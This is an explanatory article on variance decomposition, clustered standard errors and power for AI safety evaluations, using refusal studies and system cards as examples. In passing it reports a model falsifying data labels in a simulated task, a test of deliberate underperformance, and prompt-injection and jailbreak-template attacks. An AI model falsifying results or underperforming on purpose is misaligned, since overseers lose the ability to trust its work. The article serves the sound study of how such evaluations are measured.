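# Variance decomposition and statistical power for planning safety evaluations

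## What a safety evaluation estimates and why its score varies

A safety evaluation tests how often an AI model does something that its developer, a regulator or the public doesn't want it to do, such as giving working instructions for a crime. In a simple form, an evaluator gives the model a set of harmful requests, a judge (a person, a rule or another model) labels each answer, and the evaluator reports the share of answers that complied. That share is an estimate, and it would have been different with other requests or another judge. Variance decomposition splits this variation among its sources. An evaluator who knows roughly how much each source contributes can work out in advance the smallest difference between two models that a planned evaluation could detect, and where spending more would make the estimate more precise.

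### One score, followed through

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) took 876 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and sent each one 20 times to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model whose weights Meta publishes. A larger Llama model classified the answers as refusals, partial help with warnings, or compliance. It labelled 83.1% of the answers as refusals, 10.9% as partial help and 5.9% as compliance.

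Producing those numbers involved five steps at which a different sample could have been drawn. The first is the choice of items, where an item is one test request, whatever its wording. The 112 requests (of 876) that touch on copyright had the highest compliance rate of any category, 45.9%, so a collection with fewer of them would have made the same model look safer. The second is the wording. Larsen used each request as the collections print it, so the results don't show how much rephrasing would change the score.

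A model's answers to the same request also vary, because a language model draws its text piece by piece from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Larsen collected 20 answers to each request, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. For 32% of the requests, the label changed at least once among the 20 answers. Even at temperature zero, where the model should always take the most likely continuation, labels differed among the five answers for 5.1% of requests. Larsen suspects that rounding differences in the graphics processors and some inconsistency in the judge caused the differences at temperature zero.

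The score also depends on which model judges the answers. When a second model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled the same Llama answers, the refusal rate fell from 83.1% to 79.3%. Both judges also labelled answers from a second small model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Across both models' answers, the compliance rate was 5.6% with the Llama judge and 8.3% with Haiku, about 50% higher. In 3.61% of pairs of identical Qwen answers, Haiku gave the two answers different labels.

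Variation from the training run is easy to overlook. Larsen's seeds changed only the answers, not the model. Repeating the training with the same recipe and a new random seed would produce a slightly different model, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) counts training seeds among the sources of noise in a score.

Five numbers describe such a design: N items, V wordings, K answers per item and wording, M judges and R training runs. For Llama, Larsen used N = 876, V = 1, K = 20, M = 2 and R = 1.

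Scores from large developers' evaluations of deployed models also change between reports. Anthropic tests its models on harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gave another model, Claude Fable 5, a harmless response rate of 98.51% (±0.14%) on the consumer site claude.ai. In September, the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gave 99.54% (±0.07%) for the same older model on the same site, lowering the share of harmful responses from 1.49% to 0.46%. Anthropic attributes such differences to "routine evaluation updates". A new sample of requests probably doesn't explain the change, because the rate for Fable 5 without the site's standing instructions was 96.94% in both cards. The July margin of ±0.14% did not account for whatever caused the difference.

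### Standard errors, intervals and two kinds of mistake

The standard error is the standard deviation that an estimate would show if evaluators repeated the whole evaluation many times with fresh draws. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives it by treating the items as a random sample from a large unseen population. For a rate p with one answer per item, the formula is √(p(1 − p)/N). If Larsen's evaluation had taken one answer to each of the 876 requests and found the same 83.1% refusals, the standard error would be √(0.831 × 0.169/876), or about 1.3 percentage points.

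A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, here from 80.6% to 85.6%. Of 100 intervals built this way from 100 fresh samples, about 95 would contain the population rate. This coverage is less reliable for small evaluations, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, advise against the usual method below a few hundred items. Haiku's figure of 79.3% lies outside the interval. The arithmetic is correct, but the formula accounts for variation from sampling items and answers, not from changing the judge.

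A comparison of two models can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a declared difference between models that are equally safe. At the customary 5% significance level, about 5 of every 100 comparisons between equally safe models produce one. A false negative is a real difference that the test misses. Power is the probability of detecting a real difference of a given size, so a test with 80% power misses 20 of every 100 real differences of that size. A design with 80% power for a difference of 3 percentage points, the case Miller works through, has only about 15% power for a difference of 1 point. A later section gives the formula that relates power to the number of items.

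### Three claims from one set of answers

Whether a source of variation counts as error depends on the estimand, which is the quantity the score is supposed to estimate. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) points out that one run can support several estimands, and that models may rank differently under different ones. Most of what people want to conclude from a safety evaluation falls under three claims.

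"This model on these items" is the narrowest estimand. Wang argues that it suffices for a driving theory test with public questions, because those specific questions matter and only the randomness of the answers counts as error. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for testing enterprise AI systems, also adopts this estimand. It describes its score as a census of a locked bank of tasks, with no sampling error and no claim about enterprise tasks in general. But it ranks one system above another only where an interval for their difference excludes zero, and it concedes that this ranking involves a second estimand.

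Most readers of a safety score want to know how the model would perform on items like the ones tested. Nobody expects real users to type Larsen's 876 requests word for word. The selection of items is therefore a source of error, and repeating the same items does not reveal it. Wang notes that an evaluator can run the same questions repeatedly, find that the score barely changes, and still not know how it would change with a different, equally good set of questions.

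A statement such as "this kind of safety training halves compliance" is a claim about models trained by that method. Variation between training runs therefore also counts as error, and adding requests does not reduce it. *Bioacoustic Field Research*, a primer on playing recorded calls to primates, warns that an experimenter who tests one animal 20 times has a sample size of 1. In the same way, 17,520 answers from a single training run provide a lot of evidence about that run but are still a sample of one for the training method.

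| Source of variation | "This model on these items" | "This model on items like these" | "Models trained by this method", on items like these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers | Error | Error | Error |
| Items | Not error | Error | Error |
| Training runs | Not error | Not error | Error |
| Wordings | Error, unless the claim names the wording | Same | Same |
| Judges | Error, unless the claim names the judge | Same | Same |

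Published claims tend to be vague about the last two rows. For example, "The model refuses 83.1% of these requests" is strictly a statement about the model, one way of phrasing each request and one Llama judge, though it sounds as if it is only about the model.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draws this distinction about items in its report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of items in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential items similar to those. Using 22 language models and three benchmarks, it compares ways of estimating both, including a family of regression models described in a later section. The best estimates of the two accuracies are often nearly equal,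 but their uncertainties differ. According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, the usual standard error (the standard deviation of the item scores divided by √N) gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy.

Suppose a model faces 100 harmful requests, and it always complies with the same 10 and always refuses the other 90. Its compliance rate on these requests is exactly 10% on every repetition, so the correct standard error for these items is zero. The usual formula gives √(0.1 × 0.9/100), or 3 percentage points. That is the correct standard error for estimating compliance with similar requests, because another 100 might easily have contained 7 or 13 that the model complies with. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, and NIST reports such pairs on GPQA-Diamond, a set of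 hard science questions. Reporting only that "the difference is significant" leaves unclear which accuracy is meant.

### Fixed and random factors

A factor is anything that takes several levels in a design, such as "judge", which had two levels in Larsen's evaluation. Statisticians call a factor fixed when the conclusion concerns only the levels tested, and random when those levels stand for a wider population. The same items are therefore a fixed factor if the conclusion is about "this model on these items" and a random factor if it is about "this model on items like these".

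Researchers differ, with good reason, on which factors to treat as random and which as fixed. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats items and wordings as random because the conclusion should hold for other items and wordings that might have been used. Messing treats the judge as fixed because evaluators usually pick a judge on purpose and do not want to generalize to all judges, and treats temperature as fixed by analogy with a dose. An evaluator who suspects that a rival laboratory would have picked another judge has reason to treat the judge as random.

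*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) goes further and treats both scaffolds and benchmarks as random, to find out whether a model's position would hold if either changed. (A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tasks and tools.) The study used five models, four scaffolds and four benchmarks to estimate a generalizability coefficient, which is roughly the share of the variation in average scores that reflects lasting differences between models. The estimate was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.88. The paper concludes that the data could not justify using a single composite safety index as an input to deployment decisions. Treating a factor as random gives a useful answer only when the evaluation includes more levels of that factor than most do.

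The opposite mistake is called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, which the psychologist Herbert Clark described in 1973 and *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies to claims about GPT-4. In Clark's illustration, one experimenter tests people on randomly chosen nouns and verbs and finds a significant difference between the two. Another experimenter uses different words and finds a significant difference in the opposite direction. Both analyses accounted for the random choice of people but not of words, so each result held only for its own word list. The same mistake occurs when a safety comparison draws a conclusion about harmful requests in general from an interval that reflects only the randomness of the answers.

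### Nested and crossed designs

How the factors meet each other also matters, since it decides which sources an evaluator can tell apart. Two factors are crossed when every level of one meets every level of the other, and nested when each level of one occurs within a single level of the other. Here are two ways to spend eight labels on two judges:

| Design | Judge A labels | Judge B labels | Items covered |
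|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed | Items 1, 2, 3, 4 | Items 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| Nested | Items 1, 2, 3, 4 | Items 5, 6, 7, 8 | 8 |

The crossed design shows how often the judges disagree about the same answer. In the nested design, a higher compliance rate from Judge B could mean a stricter judge or worse answers, and four items per judge are too few to tell which. However, nesting covers more items with the same number of judgements. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) compared the two designs for human annotators who rated machine-written summaries, keeping the total number of judgements equal. The nested samples reproduced the results of the full study at least as well as the crossed ones and usually better, and they always had more power. Nesting judges can therefore be the better choice for comparing systems, but it does not work for a pilot that has to measure disagreement between judges.

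Most evaluations mix nested and crossed factors. Repeated answers are nested in items, because the third answer to one request has no particular connection to the third answer to another. Comparing two models on the same requests crosses models with items. Requests about the same topic form clusters, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a design in which questions are nested in clusters and clusters are crossed with models, with models fixed and both clusters and questions random. Wordings are crossed with items if the evaluator applies the same set of templates to every request, and nested in items if the paraphrases are written separately for each request.

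### What more data can shrink

Messing writes the variance of an average score as a sum of variance components, the parts of the total variance that are due to each source. Each component stands over the number of levels that the evaluation averages across. Adding a term for training runs, and leaving out interactions (a judge who is harsh on certain items only, for example), gives for a crossed design

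$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score}) \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{NVKR}$$

The standard error is the square root of this sum. If a factor is fixed in the claim, its term drops out. More data shrink a remaining term only if they add new levels of its factor. For example, adding items reduces the item and answer terms but not the judge, wording or training-run terms.

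The usual formula gives a standard error of 1.3 points for 876 items with one answer each. If the judges an evaluator might pick differ from one another with a standard deviation of 2 points, the true standard error with one judge is about 2.4 points. A hundred times as many items would reduce it only to 2.0 points, while the usual formula would give 0.13 and overstate the evaluation's precision. Having four judges label the original 876 answers would reduce the true standard error to 1.6 points without any new requests to the evaluated model. In Messing's simulations, 95% intervals that leave out variation from wording and judge contain the true value less often as the number of items grows.

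## Differences between items and between repeated answers

Items and repeated answers are the two sources of variation that an evaluator can measure most cheaply, since one model, one judge and one wording of each item are enough. Miller separates them by writing the score of a single answer to item i as

$$s_i = x_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here x_i is the item mean, the average score the model would get on item i over infinitely many answers, and ε_i is the answer noise, one answer's score minus that average. If compliance scores 1 and refusal scores 0, x_i is the model's compliance rate on that request. If that rate is 30%, each answer scores 0 or 1, so the noise is either −0.3 or +0.7.

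The noise averages to zero on every item, which makes it uncorrelated with the item means, so the two variances add. With K answers to each of N items, the variance of the overall score is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]/K}{N}$$

Var(x) measures how far apart the item means are. E[σ²] is the variance among answers to the same item, averaged over items. These are the item and answer components from the previous section, with one wording, one judge and one training run. Adding items reduces the contribution of both to the variance of the estimated mean, but adding answers per item reduces only the contribution of E[σ²].

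For a yes/no score, the answer variance of an item is x_i(1 − x_i). It is zero for a request the model always refuses and reaches its maximum, 0.25, for one it refuses half the time.

### What repeated answers buy

Miller works through a case in which the item means are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance of the item means is 1/12. A single answer to an item with mean x, scored right or wrong, has variance x(1 − x), which averages 1/6 across items. Averaging K answers per item instead of using one multiplies the variance of the score by (1 + 2/K)/3. Two answers cut the variance by a third, four by half and six by five ninths. More answers cannot cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from differences between the items.

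An even spread describes most safety evaluations poorly, because a well-trained model refuses most harmful requests nearly every time and gives mixed answers to a few. Suppose the compliance rates follow a Beta(0.5, 4.5) distribution, which runs from 0 to 1 with most of its weight near zero and a long tail to the right. The mean is 0.5/5, or 10%. The variance between items is (0.5 × 4.5)/(5² × 6) = 0.015, and the average answer variance is 0.1 − (0.1² + 0.015) = 0.075. Answer noise then makes up five sixths of the total variance of 0.09, and averaging five answers per item reduces that total to 0.015 + 0.075/5 = 0.03.

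The model in the previous section that always complied with the same 10 of 100 requests also averages 10%, but repeated answers from it would add no information. The table gives the variance per item, which an evaluator divides by N to get the variance of the score.

| Compliance rates of the items | Between items | Between answers | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 5 | Limit for large K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
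| Always 0% or 100%, mean 10% | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Beta(0.5, 4.5), mean 10% | 0.015 | 0.075 | 0.090 | 0.053 | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| Even spread, mean 50% | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.117 | 0.083 |

With one answer per item, the two cases with a mean of 10% look the same, because a yes/no score with that mean has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 however that variance is split between items and repeated answers. One answer per item is enough for a valid standard error, but an evaluator needs at least two answers to some of the items to tell whether more answers per item would help.

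Even where repeated answers help a lot, new items would help more if they cost nothing. Suppose an evaluator can afford B answers in total, so that NK = B. The variance of the score is then

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(x)}{N} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{B}$$

The answer term depends only on the total number of answers, while the item term shrinks as the evaluator adds items. In the Beta case, 2,500 answers spread over 500 items give a standard error of 0.77 percentage points, while one answer to each of 2,500 items gives 0.60. Reaching 0.60 with only 500 items would take 25 answers to each, or 12,500 in all.

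Somebody has to write new items, remove near-duplicates and check that each request really is harmful, and a public collection may hold only a few hundred. A later section accounts for these constraints. Miller's rule for a fixed set of items is to raise K until E[σ²]/K is much smaller than Var(x), then stop. The K this requires depends on the evaluation. *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for LLM Evaluation* (2026), a guide by engineers at the job site Indeed, cites Wang's finding that variation in a model's outputs can exceed the variation from sampling the data.

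### Temperature zero and token probabilities

Setting the temperature to zero can remove answer noise, but it can also increase the variance between items. Miller advises against it unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature, and gives an example with true/false questions that the model answers in a single token (the unit of text that a model produces at each step). At temperature 1, the item means are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their variance is 1/12. At temperature zero, the model always picks the more likely token, so an item mean of 0.6 becomes 1 and one of 0.4 becomes 0. Half the items now score 1 and half score 0, which triples the variance between items to 1/4.

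With one answer per item, the total variance is 1/4 at either temperature. At the lower temperature, all of this variance is between items, so repeated answers can't reduce it. At temperature 1, an evaluator could reduce it towards 1/12 by collecting repeated answers to each item.

Temperature zero can also shift the score itself. If the item means are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, Miller calculates that temperature zero raises the average from 2/3 to 3/4 and makes the variance between items about five times as large. In the Beta case, only about 1.5% of the distribution lies above a compliance rate of 50%. If the model chose between complying and refusing in a single token, an evaluation at temperature zero would therefore report about 1.5% compliance for a model that complies 10% of the time at its normal setting.

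Real answers run to many tokens, so they don't round this neatly. Messing notes that at temperature zero, a model that reasons at length before answering can lock in an early choice that is unlike its usual answers. In Larsen's data on harmful requests, the compliance rate was lowest (3.0%) at temperature 1, perhaps because more random sampling produced less coherent answers. So it is hard to predict which way a change in temperature will shift the results. An evaluator who wants to know how a deployed model behaves should test it at the temperature its users get.

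Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all the noise either, as the changing labels in the previous section showed. Larsen compared the five answers to each request at that setting character by character. All five matched for 73.4% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, but for only 17.6% of requests to Qwen 2.5 7B. The remaining noise comes from differences in hardware, in how a server batches requests and in the provider's interface, according to Indeed. Messing cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which such differences gave accuracy scores a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points at temperature zero.

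If a multiple-choice question leads the model to answer in its first token, the evaluator can use the probability that the model assigns to the correct option as the score. That probability is the item mean x_i, so the noise term disappears. When item means are evenly spread between 0 and 1, this cuts the variance by two thirds, as much as infinitely many repeated answers would.

The method needs access to the model's token probabilities, and Miller limits it to evaluations in which the model doesn't reason in text before answering. Multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge can meet both conditions, but most refusal tests can't, because whether an answer is harmful depends on hundreds of tokens. The method is more promising for a judge model that gives its verdict in one token, since the probability of "unsafe" could replace a randomly drawn label.

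### Labels that change from one answer to the next

Larsen's study, revised in October 2026, is one of the few to measure how much refusals vary between repeated answers to the same request. It covers Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, all small models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered the same 876 requests 20 times, for 70,080 answers in all. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge, the share of requests whose 20 answers did not all get the same label ranged from 18.4% for Gemma to 27.7% for Qwen 3.

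These percentages show that answer noise exists, but they are a poor measure of its size because the chance of seeing at least one change grows with the number of answers. A request with a compliance rate of 2% has a 10% chance of changing its yes/no label within five answers and a 33% chance within 20. Pooling four temperatures also mixes the randomness of the answers with the effect of temperature.

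A better measure for planning is the share of pairs of answers to the same item that get different labels. This share doesn't grow with K. For a yes/no score, two answers to the same item differ with probability 2x(1 − x), so half the share estimates E[σ²] directly. In the Beta case, 15% of pairs would differ.

The noise also varies widely across requests. Larsen calls a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers share the most common label. With the Llama judge, 89.3% of Llama's copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of the hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. In all four models, requests with higher compliance rates had less stable labels. Larsen interprets this as wavering on borderline requests. Part of the pattern is arithmetic, though, because x(1 − x) rises with the compliance rate x when x is below a half, and most compliance rates here were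 low.

Some of the changes come from the judge. When a judge labels each answer once, E[σ²] includes both the model's randomness and the judge's inconsistency, and only repeated labels of the same answer can separate them. Larsen's character-by-character comparison provides such labels by identifying requests to which a model gave five identical answers. At temperature zero, the judge, Haiku, labelled the identical answers inconsistently for 1 of 643 such requests to Llama and 9 of 154 to Qwen 2.5. The judge alone therefore caused at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 label changes at that temperature, and probably more, since the check covers only requests with five identical answers.

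Haiku ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed to its inconsistency, but the inconsistency also depended on which model's answers it was labeling. Over all temperatures, it gave different labels to 0.44% of pairs of identical Llama answers, compared with the 3.61% for Qwen 2.5 in the previous section. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a judge's noise on one model's answers will be the same on another's.

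Larsen also tried keeping only answers that both judges labelled alike, which lowered the share of requests with changing labels from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen points out that it would be wrong to call this difference judge noise. The filter keeps any mistakes that the two judges share, and it removes borderline answers on which the model itself varied.

The share of requests that change label also depends on the number of labels. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of requests changed among refusal, partial help and compliance. Counting partial help as compliance lowers the figure to 17.8%, and counting it as refusal lowers it to 11.4%. More than half of the changing requests therefore moved only between refusal and partial help.

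Mixing the judge's noise with the model's matters less when estimating an average rate. If the judge labels each new answer separately, raising K, the number of answers per item, averages out the random inconsistency of both. It does not correct for a judge that is consistently too strict or too lenient.

### One request, an average rate, or a determined attacker

Larsen argues that single answers are unreliable, and reports how often a small sample of answers gives the same label as the majority of the full set. For Llama, one answer agreed with the majority of all 20 for 92.5% of requests, three answers for 95.1%, five for 96.3% and ten for 97.8%. These figures are somewhat flattering, because the small sample is part of the majority that it has to match. At a fixed temperature, the comparison is with the majority of only five answers:

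| Temperature | Requests whose label changed within five answers (Haiku as judge) | Agreement of one answer with the majority (Llama judge) | Agreement of three answers (Llama judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 23.6% | 90.3% | 94.8% |

Based on this, Larsen recommends sampling one answer per request at temperature zero, three at low temperatures, more at high temperatures, and ten when pooling temperatures. This advice suits classifying individual requests, for instance to decide which ones need further safety training.

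One answer per item gives an unbiased estimate of the overall rate. A request with a compliance rate of 30% scores 1 in 30% of evaluations and 0 in the others, so its average score equals its compliance rate. A single answer differed from the majority answer on 7.5% of Llama requests, but these differences go in both directions, so they do not put the overall rate off by 7.5 points. The standard error already includes them.

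Taking a majority vote on each item, which Larsen recommends for high-stakes decisions, can make an estimate of the compliance rate worse. With enough answers, the request with a 30% compliance rate would nearly always count as a refusal. In the Beta case, voting over many answers would give an estimate of about 1.5% compliance instead of 10%, the same distortion that temperature zero produced. An evaluator who wants the rate should use the unrounded average of the answers to each item.

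People trying to misuse a model can keep asking until one answer complies, so they care about how many attempts that takes. Across the four models, Larsen found at least one compliant answer for 454 combinations of model and request, about 13% of the total. For these combinations, the median expected number of attempts until the first compliant answer was two. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of this kind by the security company Gray Swan, in which attackers hide instructions in material that the model reads. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, averaged over scenarios, was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

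The average compliance rate doesn't determine the share of requests that would get at least one compliant answer in ten attempts. That share would be 45% in the Beta case and 65% if every request had the same 10% compliance rate. Repeated answers show how compliance rates vary across requests, so they are more useful to an evaluator worried about persistent attackers than the formula for the average suggests.

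### Intervals that count only reruns

Once an evaluator has repeated answers, there are two tempting ways to get the standard error wrong. One is to treat all NK answers as independent. Miller warns against this, because several answers to the same item share that item's mean. The other is to run the whole evaluation K times and use only the spread between reruns, which gives √(E[σ²]/(NK)) and leaves out Var(x) altogether. The correct method for a claim about similar items is to average the K answers to each item, take the standard deviation of the N averages and divide it by √N. For 500 items in the Beta case, the standard errors in percentage points are:

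| Answers per item | Correct | All answers treated as independent | Spread between reruns only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.34 | 1.34 | Not available |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

Both mistakes get worse as the evaluator collects more answers per item. With 100 answers per item, the rerun-only standard error is less than a quarter of the correct one. It would be right only for a claim about this model's performance on these particular items.

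The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for AI agents, reports intervals that account only for variation between reruns. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models. The published intervals separate 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other, and Messing's corrected intervals separate none.

The correction adds variation between tasks and also allows for differences between harnesses (also called scaffolds), whose effect varies from model to model with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Variation between tasks therefore explains only part of the change. Messing advises reading any interval based only on reruns as a lower bound on the uncertainty. MLE-bench and PaperBench, two tests of AI research skills, also report standard errors across reruns.

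OpenAI acknowledged this issue in its August 2025 system card for GPT-5. In a passage Messing quotes, OpenAI describes resampling the model's attempts at each problem and notes that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals".

The GPT-6 Astra card of September 2026 gives little sign that the practice has changed, though one card may not represent the industry. Its results on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) come with 95% intervals, but the accompanying text doesn't state whether these account for the choice of prompts. In a test of deliberate underperformance, OpenAI took three answers to each of 400 questions and drew Wilson intervals, which are more reliable than the usual intervals for rates near 0% or 100%. The caption doesn't specify whether they were calculated from 400 questions or 1,200 answers. Using 1,200 would make the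 intervals narrower by a factor of about 1.7. If answers to the same question tend to agree, those intervals would be too narrow to support a claim about similar questions.

Other results in the card have no interval. In simulated workplaces, Astra's rate of misaligned outcomes was 3.4% without a policy telling it when to ask the user for confirmation and 3.0% with one. OpenAI describes this as a further reduction, but without a standard error a reader can't tell whether the policy or chance produced it. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune, in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), that the card does not always properly explain how OpenAI performed its evaluations. Fortune also quotes a disclaimer in the launch post that scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result over several settings for how long the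 model reasons. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high even when the settings are equally good.

An extreme case in the card comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. The Wilson interval for that rate is very narrow, from 0.11% to 0.27%, but it applies only to reruns of that task, because K is 10,000 and N is 1. Apollo found no false labels in 20,000 further runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause.

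## Clustered standard errors for related items

The formulas so far assume that the evaluator drew each item independently, but many safety test sets contain related items. An evaluator may write 20 paraphrases of one scenario, translate a question into ten languages, or put a dozen harmful requests into the same attack template, a ready-made text such as a role-play that is meant to keep a model from refusing. Each text that the model receives is a prompt, so 50 scenarios with 20 paraphrases each make 1,000 prompts. A group of related prompts is a cluster.

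Results within a cluster tend to agree because the prompts share features that make the model comply or refuse. A model that detects an attack in a role-play will probably refuse whichever request is inside it, and a model that lacks the information needed to make a certain poison can't explain the process in any language. After a few results from a cluster, the next is partly predictable. *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference* (Cameron and Miller, 2015), a survey for economists, explains that an additional observation from the same cluster is therefore not a completely new piece of information.

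*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, gives direct evidence that outcomes are correlated among harmful requests made from the same template. It fills templates with different content and counts how often every prompt from a template succeeds in getting an unsafe answer. If prompts succeeded independently 10% of the time, all three prompts from a template would succeed for only one template in 1,000. On HarmBench, templates whose prompts all succeed are orders of magnitude more common than independence predicts.

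### The formula and its limits

Miller gives the clustered standard error for an average over n prompts. Let s_ic be the score of prompt i in cluster c, s̄ the average over all prompts, and SE the usual standard error. Then

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}(s_{ic}-\bar s)(s_{jc}-\bar s)}$$

The two inner sums add up the products of the scores' deviations from the average, over all pairs of different prompts within one cluster. The product is positive when both prompts score above the average or both below it, and negative when they fall on opposite sides. The outer sum adds these totals across clusters. Pairs from different clusters don't appear because the method assumes clusters are independent.

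Suppose an evaluator has two scenarios with two paraphrases each, and the model complies with both paraphrases of one scenario and neither of the other. The average is 0.5, and every prompt deviates from it by 0.5. Dividing by n throughout, the unclustered SE² is 4 × 0.25/16 = 0.0625. Each cluster has two ordered pairs with a product of 0.25, so the triple sum is 1 and the second term is also 0.0625. The clustered standard error is therefore √0.125, or 0.35, the same as for two independent prompts, while the unclustered standard error is 0.25.

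That is the extreme of perfect correlation, where each cluster counts as one observation however many prompts it contains. At the other extreme, scores within a cluster are unrelated, the positive and negative products cancel on average, and the usual standard error is correct. The clustered standard error can also be smaller than the usual one. If the model had complied with exactly one paraphrase of each scenario, the formula would give a standard error of zero, which is absurd with two clusters. Cameron and Miller note that with real data the clustered standard error is rarely much smaller than the usual one, and that when it is smaller, the difference may be noise.

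For clusters of equal size, the evaluator can instead divide the standard deviation of the cluster averages by the square root of the number of clusters, as in the previous section for repeated answers to an item. Clustering by scenario also accounts for repeated answers to each paraphrase, since they all belong to the same scenario.

### The design effect

When planning an evaluation, it helps to estimate in advance how much clustering will reduce precision. Suppose there are G clusters of m prompts each, so n = Gm, and that every score has variance σ². Suppose also that any two scores from the same cluster have correlation ρ, the intraclass correlation. If each score is the sum of a part shared by the whole cluster and a part of its own, ρ is the fraction of the variance that comes from the shared part.

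The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. The n prompts contribute nσ². Each cluster has m(m − 1) ordered pairs, and each pair contributes ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar s)=\frac{n\sigma^2+G\,m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect, a term from survey research for the ratio of the actual variance to the variance under a simple random sample of the same size. With 50 scenarios, 20 paraphrases each and ρ = 0.3, it is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 1,000 prompts carry as much information as 1,000/6.7, or about 149, independent ones. At a compliance rate of 10%, the usual standard error would be 0.95 percentage points, while the correct one would be 2.46 percentage points.

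More paraphrases soon stop helping. The table shows how many independent prompts 50 scenarios are worth:

| Paraphrases per scenario | Prompts | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 250 | 208 | 114 | 60 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 513 | 149 | 62 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 840 | 163 | 62 |
| No limit | | 1,000 | 167 | 63 |

The last row is G/ρ. At ρ = 0.3, going from 20 to 100 paraphrases adds 4,000 prompts but only about as much information as 14 independent ones. Writing 14 new scenarios would add more. Paraphrases also show how much wording matters, which the next section covers.

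Even a weak correlation matters when clusters are large. Cameron and Miller describe economist Brent Moulton's analysis of 18,946 workers in 49 US states, where the correlation within a state was only 0.032. With about 387 workers per state, the variance of an estimated state-level effect had to be multiplied by 13.3.

Unequal cluster sizes increase the design effect. To account for this, Cameron and Miller replace m − 1 with the average cluster size minus 1, plus the ratio of the variance of the sizes to their average. If half of the 50 scenarios had 5 paraphrases and half had 35, the total would still be 1,000 prompts, but the design effect would rise from 6.7 to 10.1.

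### Measured effects

Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. The last column gives the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio of the two standard errors.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Usual SE (points) | Clustered SE (points) | Ratio | Equivalent independent questions |
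|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 2,890 |

The design effect implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.28 for MGSM, close to the 0.3 assumed above. For RACE-H, the correlation is at most about 0.09 and passages have only 3.3 questions on average, so clustering hardly matters. DROP has both larger clusters and a higher correlation. Miller concludes that Meta's published intervals for Llama 3 on reading-comprehension tests were probably too narrow.

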